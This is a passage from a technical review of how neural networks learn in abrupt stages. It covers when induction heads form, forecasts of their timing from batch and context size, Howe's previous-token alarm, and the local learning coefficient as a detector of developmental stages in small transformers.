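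Reddy explains the abrupt step by the way the operations nest inside one another. Let b be the strength of attention to the previous token and m the strength of the matching. In Reddy's simplified formula for eight items, the attention that reaches the correct label is

e^y / (e^y + 16), where y = m × e^b / (e^b + 8).

With b and m both at 0, the correct label gets 5.9% of the attention. Raising m alone to 5 increases this to only 9.8%, and raising b alone to 5 leaves it at 5.9%, but raising both to 5 increases it to 88%. The loss surface therefore has a nearly flat region that ends in a steep drop. In simulations of this simplified model, the classifier first learned slowly to pick labels from the context, and this eventually brought the network to the drop.

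The slow phase appears to be necessary for learning the circuit reliably. Reddy removed it by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every context, so that picking a random label from the context was no better than guessing among all the labels. In a stripped-down model of the circuit, two of six seeds then learned the task and the other four got stuck. The full network also no longer learned the task reliably.

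Reddy also provides an example of a measure that changes before a transition without causing it. The probability of naming some label from the context and the total attention paid to the labels both rose during the slow phase. When Reddy stopped the stripped-down model from favouring labels over items in its attention, the abrupt transition still happened. The other two progress measures, attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label, changed only at the transition itself. Each of the four curves looked very similar across six seeds, but Reddy had first aligned the runs at the moment when each reached 50% accuracy, which can't be done during training.

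Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that a simpler strategy can hinder the formation of induction heads. They trained small transformers on sequences built from two or three distinct symbols, in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. These chances differ from sequence to sequence, so the network has to estimate them from the context. The best method is to count which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the current one. With two symbols, if A has occurred eight times before and B followed it six times, the best estimate of the chance that B comes next is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%. The network does this with a version of the induction head that averages over all earlier occurrences.

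Training went through three stages. The networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted each symbol from how often it had appeared in the sequence, and finally used what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. The second stage was a long plateau, and the change to the third was sudden. Networks trained on data in which the overall symbol frequencies carried no information learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

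Their analysis of a simplified model suggests why. Early training pushes the second layer towards correct matching, but pushes the first layer mainly towards attending to the current token instead of the previous one. That combination can produce the frequency-counting strategy. The first layer gets a useful training signal only after the second layer has partly learned to match correctly.

The two results can both be right because the simpler strategies affect the circuit differently. In Reddy's task, picking labels from the context trains the classifier, which the finished circuit also needs. In Edelman and colleagues' task, counting symbols occurs alongside a first layer that attends to the wrong position. A plateau at a known simple strategy is therefore ambiguous until we know which parts of the network that strategy trains.

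Their theory also implied a non-obvious early sign of the final drop in the loss. As the first layer learns to attend one token back, it should also start giving extra attention to tokens at other odd distances, such as three or five back, even though this is useless. The researchers found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the drop, but they did not test whether it could be used to predict the drop.

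### The challenge from function vectors

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In a 13-billion-weight model, they found heads that passed the tests for literal copying and also matched words across languages. But "in-context learning" also commonly means few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late".

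In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task, rather than on induction heads. To find function-vector heads, they shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer show the task, replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measure how much this restores the right answer.

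They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures. But the scores were related, as function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

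In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Part of the original claim still holds, because Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, not few-shot learning. Removing induction heads hurt this score more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The findings about the circuit, its sudden formation and its causal role in small attention-only networks also hold. Yin and Steinhardt undermine the inference from the loss score to few-shot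 learning in large models.

Induction heads may still help few-shot learning develop. In seven models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually after that. Many of them began as induction heads, but none of the final induction heads had earlier been function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared and continued to rise slowly for the rest of training.

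Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone to function-vector heads, but some function-vector heads never showed induction behaviour. The researchers also did not block induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still form. Without that experiment, the earlier appearance of induction heads does not establish that function-vector heads depend on them.

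## Can the timing of induction heads be forecast?

Researchers have tried two ways to predict induction heads before the bump in the loss curve appears. They can use a run's settings to estimate, before training starts, the step at which the heads will form. They can also look during training for a part of the circuit that forms earlier.

### An equation based on batch size and context size

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 32 small language models on a billion tokens of web text each. They varied the batch size B (sequences per training step) from 4 to 512, and the context size C (tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048. Most had two layers and 50 million weights, and the largest had 350 million weights. They also analysed six models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a public family released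 with checkpoints from throughout training.

To date the event, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three joined straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. The event is the joint between the first two lines, so it marks the beginning of the rise. Induction heads did not form in the runs with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens. For the other 35 models, the best fit was

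updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where an update is one training step and e^13.26 is about 574,000. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the two terms in the denominator are 2.79 and 73.5, which gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 tokens, so the heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens.

According to the equation, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. This may explain why earlier reports of when induction heads form ranged from tens of millions of tokens to billions.

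Model size had no detectable effect on timing, but the 95% interval is wide enough that a model ten times larger could form induction heads anywhere from about a quarter earlier to a third later. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also found that induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. However, Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, so models that seem to change together could differ in timing by almost a factor of two.

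### How accurate is the equation?

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the equation's accuracy. Both numbers are the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, which varied about 4,000-fold across the models. Even a poor forecast of the number of updates would therefore produce a high correlation.

A better guide is a test in which Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the updates for the other seven. The equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the held-out models. This is still a fairly easy test, because many models shared a batch size and context size. All six Pythia models did, for example, so when one was held out, the equation had usually been fitted to others with the same settings.

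The researchers also repeated six configurations with two more seeds each. The equation's forecasts can be compared with the typical result (the geometric mean of the three seeds):

| Batch size | Context size | Equation (updates) | Observed (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
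| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The timing typically varied by only 2–16% between seeds, so chance does not explain the largest errors. The equation predicts the correct order of magnitude, which is useful for deciding how often to save checkpoints, but it can be wrong by a third or more.

The equation also gives too early a date for Pythia, even though Pythia models were part of the fit. For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, it gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe tested five Pythia models with up to 410 million weights and found no induction at 1.07 billion tokens (step 512), where the best prefix-matching score was 0.019. At 2.1 billion tokens (step 1,000), the score was 0.93, so induction appeared between those two steps. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to only the six configurations in the table, which include no Pythia models, the average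 exponents changed to 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context size. That version gives about 330 updates for Pythia, which is further off.

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from definitions. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, counts a head as an induction head once it gives the right token at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, the head that ended up strongest rose from 3.9 times at 1.07 billion training tokens to 172 times at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint in Xu's main series. By that series, induction heads form at about 6 billion tokens. But a separate check found a head already at 125 times at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), so the choice of checkpoints alone changed the date by a factor of three.

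The forecast also depends on which behaviour is being predicted. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the equation to the point at which a model's top guess starts to be the correct continuation of a repeated sequence. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, this predicts about 9,200 updates instead of 2,800. A developer who cares about what a model can do would need the later estimate, which falls long after the attention pattern begins to change.

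The equation seems to predict too early a transition for OLMo, a public model family from the research institute AllenAI. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, would probably come after the transition. With 4 million tokens per update, the equation gives 1.1–1.3 billion tokens for contexts of 4,096 or 2,048. But Howe found that a first-generation OLMo model could copy only weakly at 8 billion tokens, and crossed the threshold for the transition by 12 billion. Howe's threshold marks a later stage than the start of the rise, but the whole change took fewer than 500 updates in Pythia, so this probably doesn't explain the difference. The learning rate is one possible cause, since the equation has no term for it and Aoyama and colleagues used the same rate for all the models they trained.

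### When the text repeats too little

An induction head is useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues measured the frequency and reliability of this repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "red fox saw red fox run", two of the six tokens are repeats, so the frequency is one third. The second "red" is followed by "fox" again, but the second "fox" is followed by "run" instead of "saw", so the reliability is one half.

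They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, using word-pair statistics from real text and a context of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed only above a boundary, roughly

reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378.

If 1% of tokens are repeats, induction heads require a reliability of about 89% to form. The required reliability falls to 37% when 10% of tokens are repeats, and to 20% when half are. Reliability mattered more than frequency. At a reliability of 10%, the heads never formed, no matter how common the repeats were.

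The boundary concerns whether induction heads form, not when, and its exact values don't carry over to real text. In the web text used for the main experiments, with a context of 1,024 tokens, about 46% of tokens are repeats, and 14% of those are followed by the same token as before. The formula would require 21%, yet induction heads form readily on this text. This may be partly because some repetition is much more reliable than the average, such as a full name that recurs throughout an article. The researchers also imposed their chosen values only on the second half of each artificial sequence.

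A lack of repetition probably also explains the failures with very short contexts. At 16 tokens or fewer, over 95% of the text sequences contained no repeated pair of tokens. A short context is not an obstacle in itself, because Tom Lieberum reports in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' article that networks trained on synthetic data easily learned induction with a context of only four tokens.

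Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of real text sequences that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster, but they found no significant effect on when the rise began. The correlation with timing was −0.64 across a handful of runs, so there could be an effect that the experiment was too small to establish.

### Longer contexts can also delay the heads

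Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the opposite effect of context size. They trained transformers on lists of paired tokens, such as "Y I, A X, U R, Z Y", each followed by a query token. For the query "Z", the correct output was its partner, "Y". An induction head solves this task. The training time needed to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long.

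Zucchet and colleagues explain that attention is initially spread almost evenly, so the one relevant token in a long list gets a tiny share and has little influence on the output. The network therefore gets only a weak signal to attend to it more. They suggest that the exponent is so high because the circuit needs two such attention patterns, and each slows the learning of the other. Repeating the queried pair within the list made learning up to four times faster, but too much repetition taught the network shortcuts that failed on ordinary lists.

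Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved a similar result for a much simpler network with three trainable parameters, all starting at zero. In this network, the time until all three parts of the circuit form grows with the square of the number of pairs.

These results can be reconciled with the equation because a longer context has several effects. In ordinary language modelling, the network predicts the next token at every position, so a longer sequence provides more training signal per update as well as more repeated pairs. In the list task, it answers only the final query, so a longer list adds distractors but no further queries. Aoyama and colleagues argue that in their runs the benefits of a longer context outweigh the added difficulty of finding the right token, but that the benefits may level off and the difficulty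 would then dominate. Their own results are suggestive of this. With a batch size of 16, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the observed number of updates by only about 11%, whereas the equation predicts 35%. The equation may therefore be least reliable for the long contexts that developers now use.

### The previous-token head as an alarm

The equation gives the same time for all runs with the same settings, so it cannot predict which of them will form induction heads first. Howe tried to predict this by watching for the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit.

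Earlier evidence for choosing this head was mixed. The smeared-key experiment suggested that the head affects the timing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that removing heads from a finished model cannot show such an effect. But Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments suggested that a network can have such a head and still be far from the transition.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before and passages recurred at varying distances. The event to be forecast was a copy advantage of at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. Copy advantage measures how much better a network predicts a random sequence when it is repeated. At 2 nats, the right token typically gets about seven times as much probability in the repeat. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token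 score reached 0.10.

The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm step had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event step. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the event, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training steps up to the event. Adding 975 to the alarm step would therefore have predicted every event to within 150 steps, whereas the events were spread over 1,750 steps. The Fourier counts that Sivasankar tested on grokking did not narrow down the timing in this way.

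The training-loss rule that ranked these runs equally well gave a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the most favorable threshold in hindsight. In at least one run, it triggered after the event. The small improvements in copying before the jump were almost uncorrelated with its timing (−0.03). In these runs, only the state of the circuit gave early information about when the ability would appear.

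To turn the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error, Howe used 15 of the seeds to set an interval 300 steps wide. It contained the event in all 15 of the others. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new configurations. It forecast the event for between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm:

- With a wider network and less repetition in the data, 10 of 10 events fell inside the interval.
- With a newly generated language, 9 of 10 did.

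Howe also trained networks that could not form induction heads, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in the 15 such runs at the original settings, or in the three for each new configuration.

### A language built to break the alarm

The runs without repetition were an easy test for false alarms. In Howe's first language, a network can predict the next token from the current one alone, so without repetition, attending to the previous token would not improve its predictions. No previous-token head formed in those runs, and the previous-token scores were at most 0.061.

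Howe therefore built a language in which the token before the current one also helps predict the next one. A network benefits from a previous-token head in this language whether or not it can form induction heads. As Howe had predicted, the alarm went off in all 10 runs in which the network could not form induction heads, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe fixed this by also requiring the first signs of improvement in copying, a behavioural signal, at the same test. The behavioural signal alone also gave brief false alarms, in 2 of 10 runs, but the combination gave none in either language. In the 10 runs of the harder language that formed induction heads, the combination put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The first rise in the induction head's own score ordered the events almost as well, with a correlation of 0.988, but gave only 550 steps of notice.

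The harder language is probably the better model of real text, where the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone. If so, previous-token heads should form early in ordinary language models for reasons unrelated to induction. Public checkpoints fit this. In Pythia at 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, while induction was still absent. A second-generation OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.22 at 1 billion tokens and no copying ability. Howe found this order in all seven public models tested.

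The checkpoints are too sparse to measure well how far the early warning precedes the transition. The second-generation OLMo model, for example, gained the ability somewhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens. The Pythia models also don't provide a test of whether the warning distinguishes one run from another, because they share their batch and context sizes and all changed between the same two checkpoints.

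The order is not universal either. In Muşat and colleagues' simplified network, previous-token attention provably forms last. Copying forms first because even uniform attention returns an average that includes the right answer. Matching forms second because an untrained first layer already gives each label a little information about the item before it. In Zucchet and colleagues' transformers, the two attention patterns developed together. Monitoring the previous-token head would give little or no warning in either case. In both tasks the head is useful only as part of the circuit, so whether it forms early elsewhere may depend on whether it has other uses on the training data.

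### From a fixed gap to a ratio

The 975-step gap between alarm and event grew when Howe slowed training down. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. But across 80 runs with different settings and both languages, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event. The median fraction was 0.843, so the event comes at about 1/0.843 = 1.19 times the alarm step.

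For example, an alarm at step 5,000 implies an event at about step 5,950. If a lower learning rate delays the alarm to step 10,000, the ratio rule gives step 11,900, while the fixed gap gives step 10,975.

Howe found this ratio after seeing the results, then set an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on five new runs with another learning rate. All five events fell inside the interval. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an interval that was right only 80% of the time would still pass this test about one time in three. The interval is also wide. For an alarm at step 5,000, it runs from step 5,550 to 6,800, about four times the width of the fixed-gap interval. Within a single configuration, a developer who can do some trial runs would do better to measure the gap directly.

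Howe cannot yet explain why the fraction is about 0.84. If a lower learning rate simply stretched the whole of training, the ratio would be roughly constant for any milestone before the event. The evidence that this milestone is informative comes from the runs that differed only in seed.

### How far the forecasts reach

Howe's forecasts concern one ability in two-layer networks trained on synthetic languages. The tests on larger public models confirmed only the order in which the parts appeared. Howe registered the predictions by committing them to a public code repository before the runs, not through an independent registry. One person designed, ran and scored all the experiments. To Howe's credit, the paper reports several registered predictions that failed, including one about the first language's false-alarm tests.

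There have also been few tests for false alarms. The correctly combined alarm gave none in 33 runs that could not form induction heads, but the true false-alarm rate in runs of those kinds could still be as high as about 9%. A developer of a large model normally has a single run and no blocked versions to compare it with. Howe suggests deliberately training such versions by removing the data that an ability depends on, and regards a collection of them as the most useful thing developers could take from the work.

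Both kinds of forecast, like the Fourier measures for grokking, require researchers to have studied the ability in earlier networks. Most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor, and finding one would require the kind of reverse engineering that revealed the induction circuit.

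## What is the learning coefficient, and which stages does it detect?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Unlike the previous-token alarm, the LLC does not depend on a known circuit, and researchers can estimate it at any checkpoint. It is a general signal rather than a mechanistic one, so interpreting a change in it still requires mechanistic analysis.

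### How quickly the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². If we permit a loss of up to 0.01, w can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, a range 0.2 wide. If the permitted loss is 100 times smaller, the range is only 10 times narrower, because its width grows as the permitted loss to the power 1/2. That exponent is the LLC. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the exponent is 1/4, and so is the LLC.

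| Permitted loss | Width for w² | Width for 100w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.063 |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The learning coefficient differs from curvature, the usual measure of how flat a minimum is. Curvature is the second derivative of the loss, which at w = 0 is 2 for w², 200 for 100w² and 0 for w⁴. It therefore differs between w² and 100w², even though their low-loss regions shrink at the same rate. It is also 0 both for w⁴ and for a weight that has no effect on the loss, even though w⁴ still constrains the weight.

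With several weights, the width becomes a volume. In the simplest cases, each weight that enters the loss as a square adds 1/2 to the LLC, each that enters as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. A loss of x² + y⁴ + z⁴ therefore has an LLC of 1, and x² + y² + z² has an LLC of 3/2. Real networks are highly degenerate, meaning that their weights can change in many ways with little or no effect on the loss. For example, if a neuron never switches on, changing the weights that carry its output makes no difference. A network of d weights with no degeneracy would have an LLC of d/2, and more degeneracy means a lower LLC.

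Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, also interpret the number as a measure of complexity. Halving a small permitted loss divides the volume by 2 to the power of the LLC, so the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve that loss. For example, a solution with an LLC of 10 takes ten more bits for each halving. In some cases, the exact definition also includes a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

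### Why a solution can give way suddenly

The link between the LLC and abrupt change comes from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts that probability as it sees more examples. Free energy is a score for a region of weights, and a region with lower free energy gets more of the probability. According to Watanabe's formula, the free energy around a solution after n examples is approximately

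n × L + λ × ln n,

where L is the solution's loss and λ is its LLC. The first part penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Since n grows much faster than ln n, fit matters more and more as the examples accumulate.

In an invented example, solution A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10. Solution B fits better, with a loss of 0.09, but is more complex, with an LLC of 20.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Odds |
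|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169.1 | 228.2 | Overwhelmingly A |
| 8,000 | 889.9 | 899.7 | About 19,000 to 1 for A |
| 9,118 | 1,003.0 | 1,003.0 | Even |
| 10,000 | 1,092.1 | 1,084.2 | About 2,700 to 1 for B |
| 20,000 | 2,099.0 | 1,998.1 | Overwhelmingly B |

The two scores cross at about n = 9,100. Both change smoothly, but the odds depend exponentially on the difference between them, so nearly all the probability moves from A to B within a fairly narrow range of n. The losses and coefficients of the two solutions are therefore enough to predict when the change will come.

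This prediction is about Bayesian inference, however, and ordinary training differs from it. In the formula, n is the number of examples, not training steps. Bayesian inference also assigns probabilities to all possible weights at once, while gradient descent moves a single set of weights step by step and may never reach a better but distant solution. The sudden changes seen in ordinary training may reflect transitions of this kind, but this is a hypothesis. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to networks that learn from rewards. The extended formula implies that training should move in stages from simple policies that fall well short of the best possible reward to complex ones that come closer.

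### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights and see how much the loss rises:

1. Start from the weights saved at a checkpoint.
2. Take many small steps. Each one combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise.
3. Average the loss over these steps and subtract the checkpoint's own loss.
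4. Multiply the difference by the constant that set how strongly the sampling favoured low loss.

The one-weight examples show why this works. If the constant is 100 and we ignore the pull back towards the checkpoint, the sampled weights have an average loss of 0.005 when the loss is w², and 100 × 0.005 is 1/2. When the loss is w⁴, the average is 0.0025, which gives 1/4. A more degenerate region has more places where the loss is low, so the average over the samples rises less.

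Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums and whose true coefficients are known from theory. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. For most other networks the true value is unknown, so only comparisons between estimates are informative. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is rarely true in the middle of training.

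The LLC depends on the training settings as well as the task, so two runs on the same data can end with quite different LLCs. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) each lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy.

### Polygons in a small autoencoder

The first test of whether these ideas apply to training used a network small enough for exact calculation. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrower layer. Theirs had six inputs, only one of them active at a time, and a middle layer of two numbers. Each input can therefore be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and in the solutions that matter here the tips of the arrows form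 a regular polygon. The network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth if the polygon is a pentagon, and represents all six if it is a hexagon.

The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because it fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC. The three numbers are the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and an offset called a bias.

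From these values, Chen and colleagues calculated that a Bayesian learner should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700. This is good support for the formula, though they also had to include a smaller term that depends on the learner's starting assumptions. With the two main terms alone, the predicted switch would be at about 445.

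They then trained the same network by gradient descent, starting close to a square so that it would pass through several solutions. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons and dropped suddenly between them. The estimated LLC jumped up at each drop and stayed roughly level in between.

The match with the Bayesian theory was incomplete. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent switch from pentagon to hexagon, although they had predicted and confirmed that transition for Bayesian inference. They say that a Bayesian transition need not occur in ordinary training, since a barrier of high loss can separate the two solutions. They hypothesize only the converse, that each jump in ordinary training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their calculations suggested a counterpart for most of the jumps they saw and were inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is right, a Bayesian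 calculation can show which jumps are possible but not which ones a given run will make.

### Five stages in a language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained one of them, a language model with about 3 million weights, for 50,000 steps on text from a large public collection and estimated its LLC at checkpoints throughout. The model had two layers of attention heads and no layers of neurons, a design that Olsson and colleagues had used to study induction heads.

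To divide the run into stages, the researchers smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. Each stage is a period in which the LLC rises or falls between two brief plateaus. They had to choose how much to smooth the curve and how close to zero the slope had to be, but the rest of the procedure needed no human judgement. They looked for what had changed inside the network only after they had set the boundaries.

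| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No change found |

A bigram is a pair of consecutive tokens. By the end of LM1, the network's predictions were close to the best possible from the current token alone. An n-gram is a longer run of tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux" or "framework". During LM2, the network became much better at finishing common three- and four-token sequences. It also began to use its positional embedding, the weights that encode each token's position in the text. Deleting these weights barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it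 afterwards.

The two halves of the induction circuit formed next. Previous-token scores rose in two first-layer heads during LM3 and LM4, and prefix-matching scores rose in two second-layer heads during LM4. The in-context learning score improved as these scores rose.

Four of the five stages therefore coincide with a change that researchers can interpret. Hoogland and colleagues looked for these changes after drawing the boundaries, so their choice of what to measure could explain some of the agreement. This is less of a concern for the induction circuit, because the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores came from earlier work. The boundaries also mark the circuit's formation only roughly, since the previous-token scores kept rising well into LM4. The LLC rose both when the network learned bigrams and when it formed induction heads, so a rise doesn't show which kind of change is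 under way.

The LLC curve showed the first four stages in the same order in all five runs, each with a different seed. The last part of training was less consistent, and in three of the five runs it split into two further stages. No known change inside the network corresponds to LM5, so it could be a real development that nobody has identified or just noise in the estimates.

This is evidence that the LLC changes at about the same time as the network's structure. It does not show that the change in degeneracy causes the change in structure, which Hoogland and colleagues leave to future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the evidence as largely retrospective. The measurements also took about 200 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, which is a lot of compute for such a small model.

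### Heads that connect before they work

The earliest sign of the induction circuit in this run came from a different measurement, the composition score. A second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output only if its key weights read from the same directions the first-layer head writes to. The composition score measures this overlap, and researchers can calculate it from the weights alone.

The two heads that later became induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, at about step 900. This was about 5,600 steps before the start of LM3 and 7,600 before the start of LM4, when the two heads' prefix-matching scores rose. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the network lays the foundations of the circuit before any measurable change in its outputs or attention patterns. However, attention patterns did change slightly during LM2, when some first-layer heads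 already paid a little more attention to the previous token.

The finding suggests that measures based on weights could give earlier warning than measures based on attention, such as the previous-token score behind Howe's alarm. But the researchers knew which heads to plot because the run had already finished. At first the future induction heads also composed with first-layer heads that never joined the circuit, and those connections weakened only later. Someone watching at step 2,000 would have seen connections forming without knowing which would matter. The LLC would not have helped, because it rose throughout LM2 as the network learned n-grams.

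### When the coefficient falls

Hoogland and colleagues' second transformer had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples in its context. In a simplified version of the task, the network sees the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), then the number 4, and should answer 12. The multiplier changes from one context to the next, so the network has to infer it each time. In the real task, each input is a list of numbers and the answers include some noise. Training again went through five stages:

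| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess without using the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse on unusually large inputs, weights collapse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No change found |

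In stages LR3 and LR4, the loss hardly changed but the LLC fell by 56 in total. Many of the weights in the network's last normalisation step, which rescale the activations just before the output, shrank to zero. Once such a weight is zero, some of the weights around it can vary without affecting the output, so degeneracy increases. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

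Over the same period the network became less robust. It kept improving on typical inputs, but its in-context learning got worse on much larger ones. The test loss did not reflect this because it is an average over typical inputs. The LLC fell, but a developer could not have known from that alone to check robustness.

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two standard summaries of curvature, which would have been poor substitutes for the LLC because they missed three of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising. All five stages appeared in each of five seeds, and the curves varied very little.

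The theory that inspired the method does not yet fully explain why the LLC sometimes falls. In the worked example, the LLC rises because a better fit replaces a simpler solution. A fall is still consistent with the formula, since a solution with the same loss and a lower LLC has lower free energy. But Hoogland and colleagues describe a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem, and they have no firm explanation for the small dip in the language model's LLC just before its induction heads formed.

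### Coefficients for single heads

A single coefficient for a whole network cannot identify which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the estimator in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. To get a coefficient for one attention head, they disturbed only that head's weights and held all the others fixed. They also measured the rise in loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of on the training data.

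They applied both versions to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their jobs: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, induction, or remembering multigrams (common token sequences, possibly with gaps). Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many sequences, as one would expect if the coefficient measures how much information a head stores.

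Wang and colleagues also used the coefficients to predict what individual heads do. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. They inferred that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they then removed each head in turn, the predictions that suffered most from the loss of this one tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

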